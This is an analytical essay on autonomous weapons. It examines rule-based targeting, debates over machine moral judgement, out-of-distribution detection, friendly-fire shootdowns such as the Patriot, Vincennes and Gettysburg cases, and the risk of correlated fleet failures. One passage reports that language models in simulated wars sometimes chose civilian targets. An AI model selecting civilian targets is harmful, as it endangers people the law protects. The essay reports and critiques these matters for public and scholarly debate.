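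Finally, a sound rule can fail because its input is wrong, as when software mistakes an ambulance for a missile launcher. Spiegel points out that telling soldiers from civilians is especially hard where fighters wear no uniform. People make the same kind of mistake. On 12 July 2007, the crew of an American Apache helicopter over Baghdad mistook the long camera lens of Namir Noor-Eldeen, a Reuters photographer, for a rocket-propelled grenade, and killed him, his driver and several others. Some of the men near him did seem to be armed. A rule that allowed attacks only on people visibly carrying weapons would not have saved him, because the crew believed he was carrying one.

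### The girl with the radio

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, tells a story that tests rules in a different way. In Carnegie Council's *Army of None* (2018), a talk about his book of that name, he describes lying on an Afghan mountaintop near the Pakistani border with a sniper team. *Book review* (Burt, 2018) dates the episode to 2004.

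When the sun rose, the team found that people in the nearby village could see them. A girl of five or six came out with a couple of goats and walked a long loop around the soldiers, watching them. They later heard the chirp of a radio and realised that she was reporting on them. Soon after she left, Taliban fighters arrived. The gunfight brought out the whole village, and the team eventually had to leave.

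Afterward the soldiers discussed what to do if a civilian found them again. They thought they might stop the person and search for a radio, to learn whether the enemy already knew where they were or they had a couple of hours. Nobody suggested shooting the girl. Scharre thinks shooting her would have been wrong but lawful, because she was taking part in hostilities and the law sets no minimum age. He says a machine programmed to comply with the laws of war would have killed her.

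His claim about the law is debatable. Reporting troops' position to fighters who are about to attack them generally counts as direct participation in hostilities. But the soldiers understood what she was doing only later, and until then Article 50 required them to give her the benefit of the doubt. Under the ICRC's guidance, troops also should not kill someone when there is manifestly no need to, although some lawyers dispute that this is a legal duty.

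Scharre's claim that an autonomous weapon would have killed the scout in his story assumes that its makers had told it to attack everyone it lawfully could. The law permits attacks on combatants but does not require them. Arkin's governor would have blocked the attack unless a written order covered scouts, and a rule against attacking anyone without a visible weapon would also have spared her. The story is therefore a better argument against programming a weapon with the law alone than against programming it with more conservative rules.

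However, these rules would have spared the girl for reasons that have little to do with her being a child. The visible-weapon rule protects her because a radio isn't a weapon, so it also protects a grown man using a radio to direct artillery onto a town. An army that lost people to such spotters would soon allow attacks on anyone using a radio to report on its troops, and the girl would become a target again unless somebody remembered to exempt children. The exemption would need a measurable sign of childhood, such as a height below 130 centimetres, which would leave out a boy of 13 whom the Taliban had forced to do the same job. Scharre's team did not need a rule about children to spare the girl.

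The soldiers also had a solution other than firing or holding fire. They could walk up to the next stranger and look for a radio. A drone whose rules cover only when it may attack has no such option, so the best it can do is leave the scout alone and let her finish her report.

### Rifles, white cloths and covered lorries

In the same mountains, Scharre often saw armed men who were not fighters but were guarding their property against bandits, because there were no police. Noor-Eldeen died because people mistook a camera for a weapon, and better sensors would make that error less likely. But even a perfect sensor could get an Afghan herdsman killed by correctly identifying his rifle, if the rule treated every armed man as an enemy. Preventing that would require a better rule or knowledge of the local customs.

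Recognising surrender is difficult for similar reasons. As Scharre explains in the Carnegie Council talk, an engineer might program a weapon to spare anyone who raises his arms and waves a white cloth. An enemy soldier would have to know that signal, and the usual one may be different where he comes from. A soldier who lies face down with his rifle pushed out of reach has surrendered in any reasonable sense, but the software would not recognise it. Armies can reduce the problem by publicising a signal. In 2022 Ukraine released a video on how Russian soldiers could surrender to a drone, though it could help only those who had seen it.

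A broader rule that spared anyone who might be surrendering would protect the man on the ground, but fighters who learned which gestures stop the weapon could make them while they kept advancing. Feigning surrender in order to kill is unlawful. Scharre expects people to recognise many such tricks from the wider situation, which machines are bad at judging. If the tricks stopped the weapon, any troops it was guarding would be in danger. Scharre reports an argument that machines should be barred from targeting people because the task is too hard for them, but he does not commit himself to it.

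An autonomous weapon cannot apply a prohibition that depends on facts its sensors don't detect. If the enemy convoy in the ethical governor's simulated mission had been carrying captured soldiers from the drone's own army, the governor would still have allowed the bombing, because it had no information about who was inside the lorries.

The programmers could prohibit attacks on vehicles carrying prisoners, but a camera cannot see through canvas, so the prohibition would never stop an attack on a covered lorry. They could instead require positive evidence that no prisoners are aboard. That would protect the prisoners, but it would also rule out attacks on every covered lorry the enemy owns, which few commanders would accept. A prohibition protects only people whom its author thought to name and whom the sensors can recognise, so even a thorough author could not protect these prisoners with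 one.

A human crew would not necessarily do better than an autonomous weapon. In September 1944 the American submarine Sealion torpedoed the Rakuyō Maru, an unmarked Japanese ship carrying more than 1,300 British and Australian prisoners, most of whom died. The crew's judgement could not prevent this because they did not know the prisoners were aboard. But a pilot who had heard in a briefing that the enemy was moving prisoners that morning might hesitate to attack covered lorries that could be carrying them, without needing a rule that linked the briefing to the lorries.

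### The argument that rules cannot replace judgement

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser think that cases like these reveal a permanent limit and not a gap that better programming could fill. The legal scholar John Danaher sets out the core of their argument in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015). With the steps needed to reach a conclusion about weapons, it runs as follows:

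1. A weapon can exercise moral judgement only if somebody can reduce moral judgement to a complete list of principles.
2. Nobody can reduce it to such a list.
3. Therefore, a weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.
4. Whoever decides to kill in war must exercise moral judgement.
5. Therefore, nobody should leave that decision to a weapon.

Purves and his co-authors base their claim that no complete list is possible on the work of philosophers such as John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that however carefully someone drew up a moral code, cases would turn up in which applying it mechanically seemed wrong. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that moral judgement consists of general principles at all. Both views are contested, but even some philosophers who believe in moral rules accept that applying them mechanically can go wrong. John Stuart Mill, for instance, wrote that human affairs are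 too complicated for rules of conduct without exceptions.

The claim that a weapon needs such a list has become less convincing. Danaher objected in 2015 that a machine could learn from many sample cases without anyone stating the principles behind them, and language models now do something close to this when they interpret an order in plain English. This may not be real moral judgement, which Purves and his co-authors suspect requires consciousness or practical wisdom. The more pressing problem for armies is that nobody can read or verify learned judgement as they can a written rule, and the models in Drinkall's simulated wars sometimes chose civilian targets.

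Defenders of autonomous weapons object most strongly to the requirement that whoever decides to kill must exercise moral judgement. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), an essay on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, argues that near-future weapons have no moral autonomy to misuse. It holds that they work in narrow domains, get their goals from people, and can malfunction but not commit war crimes. It applies moral and legal standards to the whole system, including the commander, and concludes that the machine's inability to make moral judgements does not matter.

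A commander's judgement before launch covers only the cases he foresaw. If he knows that a wood holds only tanks, he has judged the attack before he launches the munition. If villagers arrive after the launch, he has made no judgement about them, and by assumption the machine can't make one. The system as a whole then includes a person capable of judgement, but he had no chance to judge the attack with the villagers present.

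Danaher also separates three kinds of mistake. A weapon can get the facts wrong, use the wrong moral considerations, or carry out a sound decision badly, for instance too late. Purves and his co-authors accept that machines might get facts and timing right more often than people. Danaher then imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks a morally inappropriate target 20 per cent of the time, and a machine with no moral judgement that does so 5 per cent of the time. It is hard to justify the additional deaths by appealing to the soldier's better reasoning. Purves and his co-authors answer that acting for the right reasons matters in itself, but they do not treat this as grounds for an absolute ban. They accept that it could be outweighed if a weapon did significantly better than soldiers.

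Peter Asaro, a founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, argues that no weapon should start an attack without a human decision, however few mistakes it makes. He starts from the claim that applying international humanitarian law takes interpretation. For example, under the ICRC's guidance, deciding whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities means judging whether the act is likely to cause enough harm, whether it causes that harm directly, and whether the person means to help one side against the other. Asaro then argues that the law imposes a duty to deliberate about the lives at stake, which is different from producing the right output. He holds that only a human being can carry out that duty, and that a commander may hand authority to kill only to someone who can bear responsibility for it.

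The weakest step in Asaro's argument is the duty to deliberate, because it is unclear that the law requires deliberation about each victim, and armies have long fired artillery without it. His practical suggestion is stronger. If software could tell civilians from fighters better than soldiers can, an army could use it to advise soldiers and get most of the benefit while a person still decided. This would not work for drones that are meant to attack after jamming has cut their radio link.

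### Soldiers misjudge new situations too

The failure of rules in unforeseen circumstances proves little about autonomous weapons unless people handle the same circumstances better. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Navy's research office, agree with Arkin that the goal is a machine that performs better than soldiers do, not an infallible one. They call this a low but important standard, given how often soldiers break the rules. The crew over Baghdad mistook an unusual object for a familiar one, as did the drone operators in Kabul who took water for explosives.

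Lin and his co-authors add that engineers need not build a truly ethical robot, only one that follows the law and its orders, or that acts ethically in the specific situations where an army will use it. This sensibly narrows the problem, but it assumes that somebody can list those situations. In a village, the list has no obvious end. The assumption is reasonable under the sea, where, as Scharre notes, a large metal object is a military submarine, possibly a friendly one, and not a hospital. Even Sparrow, whose *Robots and Respect* defends the intuition that something is wrong with autonomous targeting, finds the case for using it in restricted domains stronger than critics have typically acknowledged.

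Defenders have a better reply in the case of villages. A weapon's rules can make it abstain from attacking in any situation it does not recognise. It would then not have to judge unfamiliar situations correctly, and would need far less judgement than Purves and his co-authors suppose. Such a rule would cover cases nobody had listed, which no prohibition on particular targets can do.

### Noticing what is unfamiliar

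To follow that rule, a weapon must detect that a situation is unfamiliar, and it can get this wrong too. Engineers call this out-of-distribution detection. One common method treats a network's low confidence as a sign that an image is unfamiliar. Another measures how far the image lies from the training examples in the network's internal representation.

Yucen Lily Li and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that neither method measures unfamiliarity. A network can give a low confidence score to a familiar object, such as a tank half hidden by a barn, and a high score to a kind of object that was not in its training data. In their example, software trained only to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other if the picture contains a feature that separates cats from dogs. They found that larger models,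 more data and training on sample outliers did not solve the problem. Calibrating the scores would not solve it either, because calibration on familiar objects does not ensure accurate scores for strange ones.

Test results from one field also transfer poorly to another. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod et al., 2025) compared 24 detection methods on medical images and found that conclusions from benchmarks of everyday pictures did not carry over. Neither study involved weapons, but an army that chose a detector because it did well on photographs of animals would have little reason to trust it with infrared video of a battlefield.

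Suppose, using invented figures, that a drone encounters 1,000 familiar objects and 100 unfamiliar ones, and its detector accepts 95 per cent of the familiar objects and rejects 60 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. The detector wrongly rejects 50 familiar objects, some of them lawful targets, and passes 40 unfamiliar ones to the classifier, which assigns each one to a class it was trained on. A stricter setting would catch more of the 40 but also reject more lawful targets. To find out how many unfamiliar objects the detector misses in practice, testers would have to show it some, and they can only use the ones they think of.

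A more basic difficulty is that a situation can be new even when everything in the picture is familiar. The detector might never have flagged the girl on the mountain, because girls and goats are common sights in Afghanistan. The lorries full of prisoners look like any other lorries. Conversely, the software may flag a tank under fresh snow as very unfamiliar, although it raises no new legal question. Detectors compare images with earlier images, but the girl's case was hard because of what her walk around the soldiers meant.

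People fail at this too, as they did in Kabul, and nobody seems to have compared how well soldiers and machines do at it. Soldiers do have one advantage in that they can respond to a clue nobody told them to look for, as the helicopter pilots in Uruzgan did when they saw brightly coloured clothes.

### Why adding rules does not end the problem

After each mistake, an army can add a rule to prevent a repeat. This works well when one fault causes most of the mistakes. If a weapon goes wrong in 1 per cent of encounters because it mistakes parked buses for missile launchers, one rule about buses could remove nearly all the errors.

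Writing a new rule after each mistake works badly when the mistakes come from many different rare situations. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of unforeseen situation, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in any encounter and each leading to a wrongful attack. The error rate is then 1 per cent. In 10,000 encounters, an army would carry out about 100 wrongful attacks and discover about 95 kinds of situation, because a few would occur more than once. Writing a perfect rule for each of those 95 would reduce the error rate only to about 0.9 per cent.

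The new rules would still be imperfect, because they would use general terms that have unclear cases of their own. After the strike in Kunar, an army might forbid attacks on people carrying sickles. Fighters who bury bombs beside roads would then start to carry sickles. The army might add an exception that allows attacks on anyone digging near a road, and the next victim could be a farmer clearing an irrigation ditch. Each exception also has to fit with every earlier rule. Twenty rules can interact in 190 pairs, and a hundred rules in 4,950, not counting interactions among three or more rules.

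Rules can also go out of date even when nobody has made a mistake. Scharre's example is the Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1980s arrangement among states to limit the spread of missiles. It classed drones as missiles, which made sense when drones were simple one-way targets for gunnery practice. Drones later came to resemble ordinary aircraft, some of which can fly with or without a pilot, but the old classification still applied to them. A list of vehicles in a munition's memory could go out of date in the same way if an enemy mounted rockets on a milk tanker, or a charity bought surplus armoured cars to carry patients.

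Hart observed that legal systems handle unforeseen cases by leaving some questions open for an official to settle when they arise and the facts are known. An army can do the same by having the weapon refer doubtful cases to an operator, but this works only if the radio link holds and the weapon detects that the case is doubtful.

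## Accidents with weapons that followed their rules

The best-documented cases of a weapon applying its rules to the wrong object come from air defence. The American Patriot system shoots down aircraft and missiles from the ground, and its software classifies what its radar detects. In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen, and an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery.

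The Patriot missile system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the attack, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. These descriptions come from *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years. In automatic mode, Patriot is what the Pentagon calls an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, like a warship's missile defence.

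### The Tornado

Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado began its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on its screen indicated that the battery was under attack from an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew fired a Patriot missile, which hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet and killed the pilot and navigator.

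The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's Board of Inquiry, explains why the Patriot system mistook a jet for a missile. Patriot's computer classified objects by their flight profile and other features. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

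Another criterion was the lack of a reply to the battery's identification friend or foe (IFF) system. IFF sends a coded radio signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. The software counted silence as evidence of an enemy, although a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would also be silent. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the crew no warning. The battery was using an encrypted mode of IFF and had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Board believed the missing codes made the accident more likely, although a transponder without power might not have answered in either mode.

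The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. It had a threatening symbol and no reply to go on, but little else, because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It could reach its headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Board concluded that if this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

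American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American inquiry concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within its procedures and rules of engagement. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had misidentified the jet "in following its self-defence rules of engagement".

More cautious rules could well have saved the Tornado. Tighter criteria would have sacrificed only the ability to recognise missiles that Iraq was unlikely to have. The army could also have allowed a battery without its codes or its data link to fire only at ballistic missiles. That would have been a harder choice, because a real anti-radiation missile might then have destroyed the radar and killed the people near it.

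### The F-16 and the F/A-18

On 24 March, about 30 miles south of Najaf, an American F-16 fired an anti-radiation missile at a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the jet. US Central Command said the missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody (Fox News, *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*). The pilot took the battery for an enemy one for much the same reasons that the Patriot crew had taken the Tornado for a threat. It was behaving like a threat, and nothing marked it as friendly. A rule against firing at radars in areas where allied batteries were operating might have prevented the attack, if pilots had known where those areas were. Central Command released few details, so it is hard to be sure.

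After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any Patriot fired. They left the system in automatic mode but ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready. This conservative rule failed on 2 April.

In Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at the command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor approached, its seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and found a US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

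Central Command gave a different account, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Two batteries and the command centre all mistook White's jet for a missile, and the matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident". The centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an unofficial copy of an NBC report, quotes the inquiry as finding that soldiers violated "proper procedures for obtaining launch status". The people involved may therefore have broken a rule, although the software seems to have worked as designed. If the two batteries' radars and software were prone to the same error, the second battery's report added much less evidence than it appeared to.

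The standby rule controlled the launchers, but the commanders had left the decision to fire with the computer. Semi-automatic mode would have given them the second look they wanted. However, Hawley says that intercepting a ballistic missile is too complex and fast for people to take part directly, so the commanders would have given up some of their missile defence by using that mode.

The Air Force then forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Patriot units did not fire again in that campaign, so they caused no more friendly fire. Hawley writes that the order effectively took Patriot out of the fight, and that luckily no more ballistic missiles came.

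### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance and judged its missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight clear successes and one probable success. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days.

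Patriot engaged only 11 objects in all, and two of them, or 18 per cent, were friendly aircraft. As a share of the 41,000 sorties flown, those two losses are about one in 20,000, which makes the system look very reliable. The two figures differ because real threats were so rare.

The Board identified three main shortfalls. The encrypted IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it. Air defence systems did not share a common picture of the sky, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation was designed for heavy missile attacks and was poorly suited to a sky with thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile. The Board recommended fixing the IFF, improving what each system knows about the others' targets, and giving operators more oversight and control.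 It also wanted safe return corridors for aircraft, which are a type of area limit.

Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that if Patriot crews could not tell a missile from an aeroplane, they needed "much more restrictive rules of engagement".

Hawley doubts that operator control helps much without better-trained operators. He writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". People are bad at watching a machine that almost never errs and then stepping in at the right moment. A general described the job to him as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. The army later taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new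 Patriot software, particularly when events did not follow the script.

How far this record applies to newer weapons is uncertain. In 2003, Patriot's computer used criteria that people had programmed, so investigators could see which ones the Tornado had met and recommend tighter ones. A neural network might make the same mistake less often, but investigators would have no such list of criteria to examine when it did. Patriot's task was also easier in one respect than that of an attack drone over a village, because friendly aircraft carry transponders and follow published routes, while the civilians a drone has to recognise do not.

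### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computer was right but the crew misread it, unlike the Patriot crews, who trusted a computer that was wrong.

The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, examined the recordings from Aegis, the ship's air defence system. Aegis had correctly tracked the airliner, which was climbing and sending a civilian transponder code. But crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship and had sent a code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

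A software rule that blocked launches against any aircraft that was climbing and sending a civilian code might have saved the airliner, and Aegis already had the information needed to apply it. The rule would have carried a risk, because military aircraft can also send civilian codes, and an enemy who knew the rule could exploit it. But the case is strong evidence against assuming that a human decision makes an attack safer. Arkin's explanation is that people under stress fit new facts to what they expect, which describes this crew well.

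The equipment on the Vincennes was working, but it was hard to read. The ship's large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so a sailor had to compare successive altitude figures on a small screen. *Machine Failing* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, uses the Vincennes and the 2003 Patriot incidents as evidence that such accidents can result from software design decisions made decades earlier, often by contractors who heard little from the people who would use the system.

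### The Gettysburg and Kuwait

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American Super Hornets that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first hit one jet after both of its crew members had ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing drones and anti-ship missiles at the carrier's group that night, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jets for missiles.

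The Navy published its investigation a year later. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed and that the cruiser had tagged the two jets as "unknown". The data link that shares aircraft positions had been down for about three hours that evening. An airman called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", but the officer in charge of the watch took almost five minutes to order a cease-fire.

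When USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18, the cruiser's identification friend or foe (IFF) system was faulty and the sailors on watch did not know it, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Investigators still held the captain responsible because they concluded that his decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him. The official summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) emphasises people over equipment. It says that the ship and the carrier group had trained together too little, and that nobody on the cruiser challenged the mistake forcefully enough.

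A rule against firing when IFF is broken would not have helped, because the crew thought it was working. The Navy would have needed a rule that required proof that IFF was working, for example that the ship had correctly identified a known friendly aircraft in the last ten minutes. Such a rule might have protected the Super Hornets, but with a fault like this one it could also have stopped the ship from shooting at real missiles.

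On 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters amid an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones, according to U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. Unnamed sources told Air & Space Forces Magazine, for *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, a jet with a human pilot, was believed to be responsible, so the cause may not have been an automated missile battery. Central Command would not comment while it investigated, and nobody can say which rule would have helped until investigators publish the cause.

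### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who had studied the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents however carefully people run them. He described these systems as both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that neither designers nor operators expect. In a tightly coupled system, one event leads to the next so quickly that nobody has time to step in. When a system is both, small failures will sooner or later combine into a large one. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from how the system is built, not because they happen often.

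The Tornado accident fits this description. A silent power fault, missing codes, broad criteria and a delayed shipment of radios were each minor, but together they killed two people within about a minute. Perrow also warned that safety devices can cause accidents by making a system more complex. The standby rule for Patriot launchers did this by giving an ordinary order to get ready a second meaning, which the tactical director either did not know or forgot.

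Paul Scharre, the former Ranger, applied the idea to autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). He particularly fears what he calls mass fratricide, in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side because of hacking, enemy manipulation, a software error or an unexpected interaction with their surroundings. According to Gizmodo's summary, he argues that a complex weapon has too many possible interactions for anyone to check them all, so armies can reduce the risk but never eliminate it. The Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, in 2012, also aimed only to minimise failures, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and listed "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among their causes.

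Some researchers reply that certain organisations run complex and dangerous systems with very few accidents. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe call them high-reliability organisations, and their members stay alert to small signs of trouble. Hawley lists air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier decks as examples, and says that Patriot units did not qualify in 2003 or 2017. But on the same deployment as the Gettysburg incident, the carrier Truman lost one jet when its brakes failed during a sharp turn and another when an inadequately maintained wire for stopping aircraft on deck gave way. One hard deployment doesn't refute the theory, but it suggests that reliability is hard to maintain in combat, where armies would use autonomous weapons.

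Ding objects that both theories focus on the people operating a system and neglect how the military buys its software. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also treats brittleness and opacity as design problems. It recommends that officials certify weapons before awarding contracts, because little can be changed once a weapon is in the field.

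People had foreseen much of what happened in 2003, which also counts against Perrow's theory. Exercises had exposed the IFF problem. In 1992 Hawley had written a paper warning about automated air defence, and one of the army's investigators told him that it "predicted everything that happened". Hawley still calls the shootdowns normal accidents. But an accident that follows 11 years of ignored warnings is weak evidence that nobody could have prevented it. The theory also doesn't include an accident rate. A weapon that is certain to fail eventually might fail every week or once a century, and an army needs to know which before deciding whether to use it.

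### A thousand soldiers and a thousand drones

Scharre's fear of mass fratricide depends on many weapons making the same mistake at once. Suppose 1,000 soldiers each make one decision a day, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting it wrong. They would make 10 errors a day on average, and between 4 and 16 on most days. A day with no errors would come about once in 23,000 days.

Suppose 1,000 drones share a fault, and on any given day there is a 1 per cent chance that conditions trigger it in all of them. They would average 10 errors a day (0.01 × 1,000), but they would make none on most days and 1,000 on about one day in 100.

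| | 1,000 independent soldiers | 1,000 drones with one shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average errors per day | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of a day with no errors | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance of 1,000 errors in a day | practically zero | 1% |

Testers can also miss the fault. If an army flies all 1,000 drones for three days, it collects 3,000 trials, about enough to show an error rate below 1 in 1,000 if the trials were independent. But the fault affects every drone on the same day, so the army has tested for it only three times. The drones have a 97 per cent chance (0.99³) of completing all the trials without a mistake, even though their true average error rate is 1 in 100.

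Real soldiers and drones fall between these extremes. Soldiers share orders and training, so their mistakes are not fully independent. The Patriot crews, for example, learned through shared training and orders to trust the computer. Drones over different towns may not meet the conditions that trigger a shared fault on the same day. A Navy officer told The War Zone that the IFF software fault on the Gettysburg was "across the board", and more than 30 American warships had taken part in the fighting by then. The other ships did not all shoot down friendly jets, because an identification error leads to a shootdown only if several other things go wrong. With an autonomous drone, fewer people and separate systems could stop such an error from leading to an attack.

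Checking the first few attacks before launching the rest would contain the fault only if its trigger was already present during those first attacks. If the trigger is snow that starts an hour later, the check would miss the fault.

An army could also divide the fleet among five independently written programs, each with its own 1 per cent fault. The average would still be 10 errors a day. The daily chance of at least one group failing would rise from 1 per cent to almost 5 per cent, but a failure would usually involve only 200 drones, and the chance of all 1,000 failing together would fall to one in ten billion. The army would have to pay for five programs and make sure they had not all been trained on the same pictures.

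These calculations assume that the trigger occurs by chance, but an enemy who discovers it can cause it deliberately, so a fault that testers put at 1 per cent could occur whenever the enemy chose. Gallego (2026), a US senator, raised this danger in a letter to the defence secretary about the planned revision of Directive 3000.09. He warned that adversaries might make hastily fielded weapons attack friendly troops or a host country's civilians, so that allies would close their bases to American forces.

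## When holding fire is not a safe answer

Most conservative rules require a weapon to hold fire in doubtful cases. Referring these cases to an operator only postpones the problem, because the weapon still needs a default if the operator doesn't answer. Making inaction the default assumes that doing nothing causes no harm, which depends on the weapon's job.

A drone patrolling over a village can usually hold fire safely. If it cannot identify a pickup truck as a military target and does not fire, some fighters may escape, but the army can look for them later. The law does not require the army to attack, and armies often hold back from lawful targets for moral or practical reasons, as Shereshevsky (2026) points out in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*.

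Holding fire is more dangerous when people depend on the weapon for protection. If an automatic gun guarding a hospital ship does not shoot at an approaching missile, the patients may die. People may also die if a drone holds fire when the convoy it is escorting is ambushed, or when a militia it is monitoring shoots villagers.

Courts sometimes treat a failure to protect as a wrong. In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces killed about 8,000 men and boys from Srebrenica, where Dutch peacekeepers were supposed to protect the population. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the peacekeepers had wronged some 350 of the men by not letting them choose to stay in the Dutch compound. It held the state liable for 10 per cent of the relatives' losses because it estimated that the men had a 10 per cent chance of surviving there. The ruling concerned shelter rather than shooting, but it gave weight to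 the harm from inaction, much as a firing threshold does.

Holding fire protects civilians only if nobody attacks them by other means. If soldiers are under fire from a rooftop and their drone does not shoot because families may be inside, the soldiers may call for artillery that destroys the whole building, a larger attack than the one the drone's rule prevented.

### When both choices breach a duty

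Suppose an air defence battery protects a hospital with 200 people inside, and its radar detects an object that is either a missile heading for the hospital or an airliner carrying 150 people. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires the crew to do everything feasible to verify the target. Article 58 requires armies to take feasible precautions to protect civilians under their control from attack. The crew could kill the passengers by firing, but if it holds fire, a missile could hit the hospital.

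The two duties rarely conflict outright in law, because each requires only what is feasible. A crew that used every check it had time for may have broken neither rule, whatever the outcome of the attack. But whoever sets the instructions for an automatic battery must still judge how much worse it is to kill 150 people than to let 200 die.

Let *q* be the probability that the object is a missile, and let *k* be how many times worse it is to kill a person than to let one die. Firing does less expected harm if

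200*q* > 150*k*(1 − *q*).

If killing and letting die are equally bad (*k* = 1), the battery should fire when *q* is above 0.43. If killing is three times as bad, the threshold is 0.69, and if it is ten times as bad, 0.88. A standard threshold of 0.95 may be defensible, but it is not a neutral default, because an engineer who applies it to this battery has in effect decided that killing one passenger is as bad as letting about 25 patients die.

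The problem is partly solvable in air defence, because some objects cannot be airliners. No airliner crosses the open sea at a height of ten metres. A ship's gun could therefore fire by default at fast objects flying that low and hold fire on everything else, which would protect the hospital ship from many missiles at little risk to airliners. No similarly clear test distinguishes a militia from the villagers it is attacking.

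### Is killing worse than letting die in war?

Many philosophers hold that killing an innocent person is worse than failing to save one, as Haque does when he sets his levels of certainty. If they are right, *k* is above 1, and a weapon should lean towards holding fire. But according to psychological research cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), people tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action even when the results are the same. Part of the preference for inaction may therefore be a bias rather than a considered judgement.

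In war, the people endangered by holding fire are often soldiers, and philosophers disagree about how much risk soldiers must take to spare civilians. *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants* (McMahan, 2010) examines a debate about Israel's 2008–2009 war in Gaza. Asa Kasher, an adviser to the Israeli military, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, argued that a soldier is "a citizen in uniform" and that a state has stronger duties to its own soldiers than to civilians in territory it does not control. Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied that soldiers taking fire from a rooftop should get close enough to find out who is inside the building, even though this puts them in more danger.

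McMahan rejects Kasher and Yadlin's argument with an analogy. If his mother sends him on a dangerous errand and tells him to protect himself even at the cost of bystanders, her duty to him does not permit him to harm them. Likewise, a state cannot give its soldiers any new right to endanger civilians. McMahan also thinks soldiers should accept extra risk because protecting others is their job, as it is for police officers and firefighters.

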